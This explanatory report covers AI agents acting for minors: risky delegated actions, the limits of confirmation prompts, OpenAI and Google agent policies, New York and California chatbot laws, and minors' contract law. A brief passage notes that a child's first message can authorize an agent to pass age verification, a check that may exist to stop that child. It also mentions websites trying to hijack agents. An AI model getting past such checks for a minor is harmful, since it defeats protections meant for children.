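# What AI agents should refuse to do for minors

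## What happens when an AI agent acts for a child?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method. It can book a train seat, for example, instead of only recommending a train. People already use agents to fill in forms, order goods and write to businesses, and AI companies want them to hand over more tasks. In June 2026, Visa made a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Selyukh reported in *Visa and OpenAI integrate Visa's secure global payment directly into ChatGPT* (2026). It was one of several deals meant to let people give a chatbot their card details and trust it to buy for them.

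Some AI users are minors (children under 18). Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that about 78% had used an AI assistant, according to The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children*. The regulator's own summary, *Talking to machines*, adds that 32% of the children who had used an assistant or an AI companion had shared personal or potentially sensitive information with it. In the countries covered by UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), children were more than three times as likely as their parents or caregivers to use AI. These figures cover AI assistants and AI systems in general, so they suggest how many children could soon have access to an agent but don't measure how many use one now.

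For each task an agent can do, someone has to decide whether it should do it for a child, involve a parent, or refuse.

### One request, many actions

When users hand a task to an agent, they also hand over choices. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task and point out that users give instructions in short, loose phrases. The agent has to fill the gaps by planning the steps, choosing among them as it goes, and deciding what to report back.

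An AI agent works in a loop. In the version that OpenAI describes in its developer guide, an application sends the model a task, and the model returns a list of actions, such as clicking a point on the screen and then typing a word. The application performs the actions and sends back a screenshot of the result. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions. Each request is a tool call. For GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes a short program, so that a single tool call can contain many clicks and keystrokes. An agent can also start other agents to help it, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that it can do so at machine speed and in numbers that no person could review.

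Most of an agent's tool calls, such as scrolling through a page of listings, change nothing outside the conversation. A delegated action is an act the agent performs for its user that has an effect outside the conversation, such as sending a message or paying a bill. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), written for an early browser agent that the company has since retired, drew a similar line between a user's goal and the steps towards it. In its example, buying a pair of shoes involves searching, going to the checkout and completing the purchase, and only the last step called for a special safeguard.

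Suppose a 14-year-old asks an agent to buy a used games console for $180 from a private seller on an online marketplace. The agent has to open a marketplace account, exchange messages with the seller, make a payment and give the seller a home address. The child may not have thought about any of these steps. Each one involves someone outside the conversation: the company that runs the marketplace, the firm that handles the payment, or the seller, who is a stranger.

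### Whose agent is it?

A principal is the person for whom an agent, human or machine, acts. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the standard American definition and stresses that it requires both sides to agree. The principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must consent to do so. Software does not consent, so an AI agent is "not an agent in law", as *Law at the Speed of AI* puts it, and the legal terms apply to it only by analogy.

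Part of the analogy is still useful. A human delegate who exercises somebody's right does not need, or gain, a right of their own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) uses this principle to argue that websites should generally admit agents sent by people who are themselves entitled to enter. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, likewise hold that an agent working inside a user's account borrows the account holder's permissions and cannot exceed them. Both works are about websites that shut agents out, and neither argument depends on age. Applied to a child, though, the principle means that an agent has no more permission than the child does. If the marketplace does not let a 14-year-old open an account, the child's agent is not allowed to open one for them either.

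It also makes the principal's identity very important, and an agent can easily get it wrong. Four cases need separate treatment.

The simplest case is a child using their own account. The child is the principal, the provider has a birthday or some other sign of age on file, and the only remaining question is which actions are acceptable.

A child using a parent's account is a harder case, because everything on record points to an adult and the agent may have an adult's access too. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, when a user signs in to a website through ChatGPT's cloud browser, the sign-in carries over to later tasks until it expires. If a parent uses the agent to order groceries on Monday, it may still be signed in to the shop when a 14-year-old uses the same computer on Tuesday. This case could well be common, because the cloud browser comes only with certain paid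 plans, and in many families the parent pays.

A parent may also instruct the agent on a child's behalf. For *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety*, Wen, Liu and Yao (2025) interviewed 13 pairs of parents and children aged 13 to 15 in the United States and asked them to imagine AI agents for the home. One idea was a household manager that would handle email and schedules. The study was small and the products were imagined, but parents ordinarily arrange things for their children. If a parent asks the agent to buy a child a game console, an adult has made the decision. But the agent may still give the child's name or address to a stranger, and a child can claim to be the parent.

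The last case is an adult whom the provider mistakes for a child. Providers that estimate age from how a person uses an account will sometimes be wrong, and an adult who is entitled to buy a console without asking anyone will then face every limit meant for children. Stricter limits make this mistake worse for the adult.

### What makes an action risky

OpenAI sorted Operator's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. When an agent acts for a child, three properties of the action matter most: whether it is hard to reverse, whether it reaches a third party, and whether it creates an obligation or reveals something.

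Reversibility is the easiest to measure. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have fixed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or could have done serious harm. In one, Operator emailed the wrong person, and in another it set a medication reminder for the wrong date.

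A user can restore a deleted draft alone, but undoing the misdirected email depends on the person who received it. Third parties can also bear losses. Zhang and Xu argue that the company behind an agent does not bear all the costs of what the agent does, and that some fall on the people at the other end of the transaction. In the console example, that is the seller, who may not know that the buyer is 14.

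An agent can create an obligation even when it makes no mistake. CBS News reports that Sebastian Heyneman, an adult who founded a technology start-up in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent did what he asked, but the opportunity came with a $30,000 fee that he could not afford.

Disclosure works in a similar way. In its advice to developers, OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a web form as transmission, even before anyone submits the form.

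The steps of the console purchase have these properties in different degrees:

| Step | How hard is it to reverse? | Whom does it reach? | What does it create or reveal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account | The child can close it, but the marketplace may keep the data | The marketplace | Acceptance of terms; a name, contact details and perhaps an age |
| Message the seller | The seller has already read it | A private individual | Possibly an offer to buy, and whatever the text gives away |
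| Pay $180 | It depends on the payment method and on the seller | The seller and a payment firm | A completed purchase |
| Give a home address | The seller cannot unlearn it | The seller, perhaps a carrier | Where a 14-year-old lives |

None of the four items in the table is catastrophic, and an adult would go through them all without hesitating. The address arguably needs the most care, but a system that checks only spending would miss it because it costs nothing.

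### Four ways to respond

An agent that comes to one of these steps has four responses open to it.

1. Do it. The agent completes the step, with or without checking with the user first.
2. Seek guardian approval. A verified parent or guardian approves the specific action, or a class of actions, outside the child's conversation. The last condition is there because anyone can type that their mother has agreed.
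3. Hand off. The agent prepares the step and leaves a person to complete it.
4. Refuse. The agent neither performs the step nor prepares it, though it can explain why and help with other parts of the task.

An AI agent should decide whether to take each action separately, rather than accept or refuse a child's whole request. For example, it might compare the prices of consoles but refuse to buy one.

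In products for the general public, when an agent hands off a step, the user completes it. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists three steps for which the agent may ask the user to take over: finalizing a financial transaction, accepting terms of service and creating an account. This puts a competent person in charge if the user is an adult, but it can also put a 14-year-old in charge of a form that the agent may already have filled in. Handing off to a parent is a different safeguard from handing off to the child, so a rule needs to specify which one it means.

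### Why a child's confirmation is a weak safeguard

The main protection in today's agents is user confirmation, in which the agent stops and asks the person at the screen to approve a step. OpenAI has its cloud browser ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or account commitment. Google aims to have its agent ask before it sends communications or submits web forms.

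Good evidence shows that confirmation prompts help adults. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. But these numbers are about mistakes, where the agent is about to do something the user didn't want. A confirmation prompt helps in those cases because the user can look at the screen and notice the wrong shoes or the wrong recipient.

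A confirmation prompt can work as designed without making the 14-year-old's purchase any safer. Suppose the agent finds the right console at the right price, the prompt shows the correct seller and address, and the child, who wants the console, presses yes. The risk is the same as it was without the prompt, because reducing it would take someone who has doubts about sending a home address to a stranger.

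So the prompt depends on the user's judgement, and even experienced adults have trouble with this. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents go wrong, and the failures participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Participants who had never encountered a particular failure rated it as less noticeable than those who had. These findings do not transfer directly to children, because they reflect experienced users' beliefs about failures rather than how carefully anyone read a prompt. Still, they give no reason to expect that a 14-year-old with little experience of agents or private sellers would do better.

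The prompt also depends on the user's answer being legally binding. Google tells users that they are responsible for what its agent does during a task, including unexpected purchases. This assumes the user can take on that responsibility, but the law often lets minors cancel their contracts. If a child's approval isn't binding, the loss may fall on the seller, a parent or the company that provides the agent, none of whom agreed to bear it.

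General guidance for developers can make matters worse when the user is a child. OpenAI advises developers to treat what the user types as valid intent, even when the request is high-risk, and to distrust instructions in web pages and documents. This is a sensible defence against websites that try to hijack an agent, but it also leads the agent to trust a child's instructions. OpenAI considers permission in the user's first message sufficient for some steps, including "passing age verification". This saves an adult a click, but it also lets a child authorize the agent to get past a check that may exist to stop that child.

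Asking a 14-year-old to confirm a step will still catch a wrong model or a mistyped address, as it would for anyone, and may be all the protection a teenager needs when the step is cheap and easy to undo. On a parent's account, however, confirmation can also do harm, because when the child presses yes, the record shows that an adult approved.

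## What may AI agents do for under-18s now?

OpenAI lets teens use an AI agent and lets parents switch off parts of it. Google limits its agents to adults, though it allows even children under 13 to use its chatbot if a parent turns it on. New York and California have passed laws on chatbots and children, but these mostly regulate what chatbots say to children. Only New York's law clearly covers general assistants that can also act as agents.

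### OpenAI's switches for parents

OpenAI gives users a teen version of ChatGPT if they state an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. It launched this version in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The teen version is available on free and paid personal plans, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, and adults the system mistakes for teens can prove their age through Persona, an outside company.

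The agent, ChatGPT Work, carries out tasks by running code and browsing websites. A parent gets some control over it by linking accounts with the teen. Either one can send the invitation, and the other accepts. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood on December 1, 2026, lists two settings specific to the agent. "Codex network access" lets code run by ChatGPT Work connect to online services, and "Cloud browser" lets the agent visit public websites. Both are on unless the parent turns them off. A parent can also set quiet hours, which block all of ChatGPT, including the agent, at chosen times.

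The August version of OpenAI's page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* had the same two settings with the same defaults. In the four months between the versions, OpenAI added a schedule for study hours and a setting for Health, a feature that can connect to a teen's health data. It also changed the listed default for using a teen's conversations to improve its models from off to on.

Neither version has a setting for purchases, messages, new accounts or home addresses. A parent of the 14-year-old who wants a used console might want to let the agent compare prices but not message a seller. But the parent can only allow or block the browser, and blocking it also stops the agent from browsing for a school project.

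Even with both settings off, the agent is still partly connected. OpenAI warns that the network setting has no effect on search, plugins or apps, and the browser setting only stops the built-in browser. But teen accounts also have feature limits and safety systems that aren't in the list of settings, so ChatGPT may not complete a teen's purchase even though parents have no separate control over purchases.

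OpenAI has made narrower controls than these. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced a setting that let parents decide whether a teen could send and receive direct messages in Sora, its video app. When a parent turns off the new Health setting, ChatGPT disconnects the teen's health data and deletes what it had synced. A similar setting for messages that an agent sends to strangers seems feasible, at least as a product feature.

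### What a linked parent finds out

A linked parent can't read the teen's conversations or watch what the teen is doing. This protects the teen's privacy, but it also means the parent wouldn't learn from ChatGPT that an agent had ordered something.

OpenAI notifies parents about some serious dangers, including self-harm, disordered eating and violence. Notifications about disordered eating cover only ordinary chats, not the company's agent, ChatGPT Work. The same is true of a newer notification that tells parents when ChatGPT has ended a conversation or temporarily suspended an account over a serious concern about violence.

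A teen can also unlink the accounts at any time, after which the parent gets a notification but can no longer manage the settings. For Health, OpenAI says unlinking removes the parent's restriction, and the browser setting presumably works the same way. The parent's control therefore depends on the teen agreeing to keep the accounts linked.

Still, OpenAI already has some of what it would need for guardian approval. It can reach a linked parent by text message, email or push notification. It also lets parents change some settings by asking ChatGPT, which shows the requested change and waits for the parent to select "Allow" or "Deny". A request to approve a $180 payment could look much the same. The main weakness is that accepting an invitation to link accounts doesn't prove that somebody is the teen's parent.

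### The Under-18 Principles

Even if parents can't limit particular actions, the model could still have limits of its own. In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI sums up its approach in four commitments: to prioritize teens' safety, steer them towards support from people offline, treat them in a way that suits their age, and be open about what it expects of its models.

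These commitments could apply to actions. A model that puts teen safety first might hesitate before giving a 14-year-old's address to a stranger. But they don't specify where it should stop, and the areas where OpenAI describes specific protections are almost all about content: self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities, and sexual or graphic material. The August 2026 update is about relationships, and says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teens, encourage them to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it has feelings. An agent could follow all of these rules and still open the marketplace account, message the seller and pay.

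OpenAI comes a little closer with the evaluations it now publishes of how its models treat under-18s, which include age-restricted goods and services. That category would cover a teen who asks for help getting alcohol, but not the console, which anyone may own. OpenAI also presents these evaluations as tests of difficult cases involving sensitive content. A model could do well on them by answering properly in text, so its score would be little evidence of what it does with a browser and a saved card.

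### Google's age limit

In March 2026, Google required users of Gemini Agent to be 18 or over and excluded supervised accounts (children's accounts that a parent manages), work accounts and school accounts, according to *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. In its August 2026 list of restrictions, Google set the same minimum age for Gemini Spark, a newer agent, and for auto browse, a feature that lets its Gemini model operate the Chrome browser.

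The age limit matters more than it did in the spring. Gemini Agent was only for Google AI Ultra subscribers, so cost alone would have kept most teenagers away. Google now offers another agent feature, Tasks in Gemini, free to adults in six countries, including the United States and India, so the age rule is the main barrier left for a 16-year-old there.

Children can still use the Gemini chatbot. According to a July 2026 help page, Google lets a parent turn it on for a child under 13 through Family Link, its app for managing children's accounts, though some features are unavailable to supervised users. Google advises these parents to remind the child not to type an address, a school's name or family information into a chat. An agent would be hard to reconcile with that advice. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, from October 2026, warns that Spark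 may give websites a user's name, contact details and files, and can choose the websites itself.

Google's adults-only restrictions cover more than actions. They also apply to Deep Research, which gathers information and writes a report, and to Gemini's features in Gmail and Docs. As a result, 17-year-olds lose some harmless help.

| Product | Policy as of | May under-18s use it? | What can a parent control? |
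|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work | December 2026 | Teens may | The browser and network access for code, each on or off, if the accounts are linked |
| Gemini Agent | March 2026 | No | Nothing to control |
| Gemini Spark | August 2026 | No | Nothing to control |
| Auto browse in Chrome | August 2026 | No | Nothing to control |
| Gemini chatbot | July and August 2026 | Yes, but under-13s need a parent to turn it on | Access, on or off |

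An age limit works only if the provider knows who is using the account. It doesn't stop a child who uses a parent's computer, where auto browse can reach every site the parent is signed in to. The child is then protected only by the safeguards Google designed for adults.

### What Chrome leaves to the adult

Those safeguards are the most detailed rules about particular actions that either company has published for a browser agent. Google divides sensitive steps into those the agent may hand off to the user and those it does itself once the user confirms.

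Spark, which can use either the user's own browser or a remote one, has a somewhat different list:

| Step | Auto browse in Chrome | Gemini Spark |
|---|---|---|
| Make a payment | The user completes it | The user confirms the purchase and may have to enter the payment details |
| Accept terms of service | The user completes it | Not listed |
| Create an account | The user completes it | Not listed |
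| Send a message | The user confirms | The user confirms |
| Submit a web form | The user confirms | The user confirms |
| Change the user's data | The user confirms | The user confirms |
| Visit a site with highly sensitive financial or health data | The user confirms | Not listed |
| Sign in to a site | The user permits use of saved passwords | The user confirms "Sign in with Google" or signs in by hand |

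Google offers both lists as examples, so the absence of terms of service from Spark's list doesn't mean that Spark will accept them without asking. But the lists do differ on payments. Under Chrome's list, the user finalizes the transaction, while under Spark's, the user approves a purchase that the agent can then make. Google's *The new era of browsing* was less definite about Chrome. It promised that auto browse would either ask for confirmation or have the user complete tasks "like making a purchase or posting on social media".

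Google says only that its agent "may" ask the user to take over and "aims" to ask for confirmation, so an auditor could not treat either list as a guarantee. Google also warns of mistakes such as "completing a purchase or ordering something without your permission". Spark can also run tasks on a schedule, and Google cautions that a user who is offline may not be able to stop one that goes wrong.

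Under Chrome's list, the console purchase would go roughly as follows. The agent finds the listing, needing only the user's approval to start the task. The user then creates the marketplace account and accepts its terms. The agent writes to the seller after the user approves the message, and the user makes the payment. The list has no separate entry for the home address, which would come under the rule for web forms if the agent typed it into a delivery page, and under the rule for messages if the agent sent it to the seller.

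This ranking is sensible for adults. Payments, terms and accounts commit the user to something, so Google has the user do them personally. A message seems less serious, so a quick look is enough. For a child, the order may well be different. A message that tells a stranger where a 14-year-old lives could do more harm than a marketplace account, which the child can close. To make its list safe for children, Google would have to reconsider which steps belong in which group, as well as change "user" to "parent".

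### New York's law covers agents but not most of their actions

By July 2026, 12 US states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. New York's governor signed the state's new law on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law, and penalties can include shutting down the chatbot, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

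The law on "AI companions", the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), covers any generative AI system that people use in natural language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" to what they enter. That includes ChatGPT, Gemini and the agents built into them. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft was so broad that it covered shopping assistants and voice assistants. The final text exempts customer service bots and tools for efficiency or research, but only if they can't respond on other topics, so general agents aren't exempt.

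The law prohibits 12 "unsafe" features for minors. Most are kinds of output, such as claiming to be human, flattering the user, or encouraging them to keep secrets. None mentions buying things, writing to other people, or opening accounts. An agent does not break any of these rules merely by buying a console for a 14-year-old and giving the seller the child's address.

Two of the prohibitions could still affect what an agent does. One bans outputs that "facilitate" certain harms, including unlawful drug or alcohol use. If an agent orders beer for a 16-year-old, the state could argue that the agent's tool calls are outputs. Technically they are, since a model produces them the same way it produces text. The company could answer that the law defines generative AI by the content it creates, such as text, images and video, and that a click on an order button is not content. The state's argument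 seems plausible, but a court would have to decide.

The other prohibition limits memory. A covered system may not use information about a minor's health, or about "matters personal to the user", if it obtained the information more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The law doesn't define personal matters, and Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse that its categories are broadly worded and somewhat undefined. If a home address counts as a personal matter, an agent could not fill in a delivery form on Tuesday with an address the child gave it on Monday. OpenAI's setting that lets ChatGPT use saved memories is on by default for teens with linked accounts in most places, and the company may need to change it for New York.

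The law may also change what companies know about their users. A company can offer the prohibited features only after it has used an approved method to check whether the user is a minor, and only if it doesn't know that the user is one. It can't rely on a user's own statement that they are an adult. In principle, an agent could also use the result of that check to decide when to ask a parent about a purchase. But the law forbids companies to use the information they collect for any other purpose, and it isn't clear whether that includes the result alone.

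### California asks companies to assess the risks

California's governor signed SB 1119 on September 10. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law sets time limits for minors and requires chatbot operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Operators will therefore need a reliable way to reach parents, which they could also use to ask for their approval.

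California leaves more of the detail to the companies than New York does. From July 1, 2027, an operator must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or "substantially modified" companion chatbot, according to the bill's official digest, published by CalMatters. The operator must also submit to independent child safety audits. If a child suffers actual harm because the operator broke the law, the child or a parent acting for the child can sue.

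This method could cover an agent's actions more easily than a fixed list of bad outputs could. An operator has to examine its chatbot's design, configuration and operation, and giving a chatbot the ability to pay for things is arguably a substantial modification. Whether the operator would then have to consider a child's purchases depends on how the statute defines "companion chatbot" and "covered harm". The digest mentions neither purchases nor messages to other people. Lawmakers were responding to concerns about children's mental health, and they named the law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. An auditor who looks only for dangers to mental health could pass an agent that gives children's addresses to strangers.

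### Three approaches

The companies take three approaches. Google doesn't let minors use its agents. OpenAI does, and gives parents controls they can turn on or off. Chrome's safeguards for adults vary by action, so a person must do some steps themselves but only has to approve others.

Excluding minors is the easiest rule to state and check, and it means the company doesn't have to judge what a child may buy. But it also shuts out teenagers who could have used an agent safely, and it doesn't protect a child who is using an adult's account. Parental switches let families make different choices, but some parents may never link an account, and those who do can't allow harmless uses of the browser while blocking risky ones.

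Grading by action can make that distinction, but it is the hardest approach to get right because somebody has to choose a response for each kind of step.

A company could combine these approaches by excluding younger children and, for teens, sending certain steps to a linked parent. Google lists steps that need a person, and OpenAI links teens to a parent, but neither company's published controls do both.

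## Can a child make a contract through an AI agent?

In most of the United States, a child can make a contract and can usually cancel it. The rule goes back at least to the fifteenth century, and it doesn't forbid selling things to children. So contract law doesn't require AI companies to adopt an adults-only policy like Google's. But judges developed the rule for people who act in person or through other people, and they have rarely had to decide whether a child can appoint an AI agent to make a contract.

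### What happens to the console purchase

Suppose the 14-year-old lives in California, and the agent buys the used console for $180. The law then works as follows.

1. The contract binds the seller, who can't back out on learning that the buyer is 14.
2. The child may disaffirm the contract, which means cancelling it on the ground of having been a minor. The child can do this at any time before turning 18 and for a reasonable time afterwards.
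3. The child returns the console, if the child still has it.
4. The seller refunds the price.

Lawyers call this contract voidable because it remains valid unless the minor cancels it. A void contract has no legal force from the start.

Cancelling a contract is easy for a minor, at least in theory. The California Court of Appeal confirmed in *J.R. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2024) that a minor needs no special words, only an act or statement that clearly shows the intention to cancel. Preston (2012) explains in *CyberInfants* that minors generally have to give back only what they still have. In most states the child gets the full price back even if the goods are scratched or broken, though about a dozen states let the seller deduct something for use or wear. In one Wisconsin case that Preston cites, a minor returned a damaged car and owed nothing for the damage.

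The California court said that treating sellers this harshly protects minors from their own poor judgement and from other people's schemes, and discourages adults from making contracts with them. The rule applies to everyone under 18, however mature, because a fixed age is easier to administer than a test of each child's judgement.

### When the child has to pay

The oldest exception covers necessaries, the goods and services a minor needs. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a Savile Row tailor sued a Cambridge student, still a minor, for the price of about £145 worth of clothes, including 11 fancy waistcoats. The tailor had to prove that the clothes suited the student's position in life and that the student didn't already have enough. The tailor lost because the student was already well supplied.

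Even when a seller wins on this ground, the minor owes only a reasonable price, which may be less than the contract price. Preston adds that food or clothing may not count as necessaries in American law if a parent could provide them. An agent therefore can't tell from a shop's categories whether something is a necessary. Whether a winter coat is one, for example, may depend on whether the child already has a coat.

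A buyer can also lose the right to cancel by ratifying the contract, which means confirming it after turning 18. In some states, minors who lie about their age can't cancel, while in others they can, but the seller may sue them for fraud. Preston points out that the seller must have made a reasonable effort to check the buyer's age, so a sentence buried in the terms of service is unlikely to be enough. A false birth date entered in a form by an agent might be stronger evidence against the child.

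### Void contracts and pocket money

Indian law is different. In *Mohori Bibee v Dharmodas Ghose* (1903), a minor had mortgaged his property for a loan of 20,000 rupees, and the lender's attorney knew he was under age. The Privy Council, then the highest court for India, held that the contract was "absolutely void" and that the minor didn't have to repay the money.

Treating a child's contract as void can leave the child unable to enforce a good bargain, so the rule may protect children less than it seems to. Indian courts later softened the rule by enforcing some contracts made for a minor's benefit, including contracts that guardians made within their powers.

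Under sections 107 to 111 of Germany's Civil Code, a child aged 7 to 17 generally needs a parent's consent for a contract that imposes any obligation on them. Without it, the contract has no effect unless the parent approves it later. The seller can ask the parent to decide, and two weeks of silence counts as a refusal. One-sided legal acts, such as giving notice to end a contract, generally need consent in advance.

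But section 110, often called the pocket-money rule, makes a purchase valid from the start if the child pays for it in full with money that a parent provided for that purpose or for the child to spend freely. A purchase in instalments doesn't meet this test until the child has made the last payment.

In Scotland, the Age of Legal Capacity (Scotland) Act 1991 lets children under 16 make the kinds of contract that people of their age and circumstances commonly make, as long as the terms are reasonable. At 16 and 17 they can make contracts generally, but until they turn 21 they can ask a court to set aside one that seriously harmed their interests.

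| Legal system | An ordinary purchase by a 14-year-old | The $180 console |
|---|---|---|
| Most US states | Valid unless the child cancels | The child can keep it or return it for a refund |
| India | Void, with exceptions for the child's benefit | The seller can't enforce the sale |
| Germany | Needs a parent's approval, unless the pocket-money rule applies | Valid if the child pays in full from an allowance |
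| Scotland | Valid if common at that age and on reasonable terms | Depends on whether similar children buy used consoles |

The German system is the closest to guardian approval. An agent could prepare an order, ask the parent to approve it, and drop it if the parent didn't answer within a set time. The pocket-money rule also shows that a legal system can require parents' consent in general without making them approve every small purchase.

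### Can a child appoint an agent?

All of this assumes that the child makes the contract in person. In 1953 the English judge Lord Denning said that a minor's appointment of an agent "has always been void", and so was everything the agent did for the minor. O'Hare's *Agency, Infancy and Incapacity* describes how a young man relied on that statement in a 1970 dispute over child maintenance. Denning, who was hearing the appeal, admitted that it had been too wide and held that a minor who can lawfully do something in a binding way can appoint an agent to do it instead. If the agent disposes of the minor's property, the minor can cancel the transaction just as if the minor had made it in person.

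American courts had mostly moved in this direction already. In an 1897 decision, a court reasoned that a minor should be able to cancel an agent's contracts on the same terms as the minor's own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, similarly lets a person act as a principal if, when the agent acts, that person would have the legal capacity to do the same thing in person (section 3.04). The timing could matter for agents that run on a schedule. If a 17-year-old tells an agent to buy a console when the price drops, and that happens a week after the user's eighteenth birthday, the purchase counts as an adult's.

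California may be an exception. Section 6701 of the California Family Code bars a minor from giving "a delegation of power", and the power to disaffirm is in a different part of the code. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015), children argued before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the section voided their consent to Facebook's terms, which let the company use their names and pictures in advertisements. The judges disagreed because a delegation of power means appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for the minor's benefit, and Facebook had not acted on the children's behalf or for their benefit.

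A shopping agent arguably does both. If a court applied Section 6701 to one, the console purchase could be void instead of voidable, and the seller might not be bound by it either. But the Facebook decision isn't binding precedent and doesn't address AI agents. The section also bars contracts about personal property outside the minor's "immediate possession or control". The judges understood this as a rule against signing away future rights, though read literally it would cover nearly every online order.

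Some minors are exempt from the bar on delegation. The California Family Code's *Effect Of Emancipation* lets emancipated minors, whom the law treats as adults for many purposes, delegate power. An AI company can't identify these minors from their date of birth alone.

When a child uses a parent's account, the parent may be bound by the contract. Under the Restatement, almost anyone, including a child, can act as an agent for someone else. If a mother asks her 14-year-old to order groceries through the family's AI agent, she is the principal and the order binds her. If the child orders a console without asking, the mother generally isn't a party to the contract. She could still be responsible if her own words or conduct gave the seller good reason to think the child had permission, or if she carelessly caused that belief and the seller relied on it. It is debatable whether leaving an AI agent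 signed in to a shop counts as careless. Card companies also have their own rules about who pays.

### Is the software an agent or a tool?

California's bar on delegation applies only if the child has delegated something to an agent in the legal sense. American law has so far treated a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. On this view, a child who buys through an AI agent is making the purchase personally.

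Some decisions about other software support the same conclusion. *Agentic commerce*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a dispute in which Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. *AI Agents are not ready* gives a more fundamental reason to be cautious about calling AI systems agents in the legal sense. Trainers, hosts, app developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it doesn't have the single principal that agency law expects. It also can't be relied on to fulfil an agent's duties, such as loyalty and obedience, and the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it.

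Electronic commerce law reaches a similar result without settling what the software is. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. UETA defines an "electronic agent" roughly as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Section 14, which Massachusetts enacted under the title *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows two such programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

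Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), nobody can escape a contract merely because software made it. But the act doesn't give children any legal capacity they lacked. According to an explanation in the Alaska Legislature's records, UETA is not a general contracting statute and leaves the substantive rules of contract unchanged. A child who could have cancelled a purchase after clicking "buy" should therefore be able to cancel it after an agent clicks "buy".

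The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that UETA lets people avoid some transactions if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error. That would help a child whose agent ordered the wrong console. The right to disaffirm also covers a child who got the right console and regrets it.

Other lawyers give agency law a larger role. Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, expects contracts that AI agents make under English law to depend on agency principles, because the software can't be a party to them. In that case, Denning's 1970 rule would apply, and the child could still cancel the contract.

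A Californian court could also decide that the child has delegated power to the company that runs the agent. This seems a more plausible route to a void contract than treating the software itself as the agent, because a company, unlike software, is a legal person and can consent to act for someone. O'Hare mentions that whoever acts as agent also takes on a risk, because an agent implicitly promises the other side that it has authority to act. If the child's appointment of the AI company is void, the seller might try to recover the loss from the company. Still, the tool theory fits existing law better, and it makes the purchase voidable in California as elsewhere.

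The law firm FBT Gibbons asks when a user's instruction and an agent's later click together amount to consent to a shop's terms. The more freedom the agent has, the harder it is to show consent. In one of the firm's examples, a household agent buys a replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. An adult could argue that they never had a realistic chance to read those terms. A child could make the same argument and also rely on being a minor.

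### Minors who clicked "I agree"

Courts have already heard disputes over terms that minors accepted online, mostly about arbitration clauses, which send a case to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Children have fared worse in these disputes than one would expect from the basic rule.

In the Electronic Arts case, a boy accepted the company's terms to play the video game *Apex Legends*. He later sued, alleging that the company had deceived players, especially minors, into buying in-game currency. He stopped playing within two weeks of suing and then declared that he disaffirmed "any" agreement he had accepted through his account. The California Court of Appeal held that this cancelled everything he had agreed to, including the arbitration clause.

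A minor trying to get out of a contract may lose in court over a slight difference in wording. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) describes a case against the game company Moon Active in which a minor's letter disaffirmed "all contracts". The federal court distinguished "all" contracts from "any" contract, read the letter as an attack on the terms as a whole, and left the question to an arbitrator. In a case about the game *Fortnite*, covered by Courthouse News, another federal judge also let an arbitrator decide whether six children had validly disaffirmed. A 14-year-old probably wouldn't know to write "any" instead of "all", and neither would most parents.

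Continuing to use the service is a bigger obstacle to disaffirming the contract. In the Facebook case, the Ninth Circuit held that the children had not disaffirmed the contract, because they kept using the site after they sued. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) applied similar reasoning to a girl who used Roblox, a gaming platform, for months after her family sued the company. The court also held that she had to arbitrate because her parents had accepted the terms and supervised her use.

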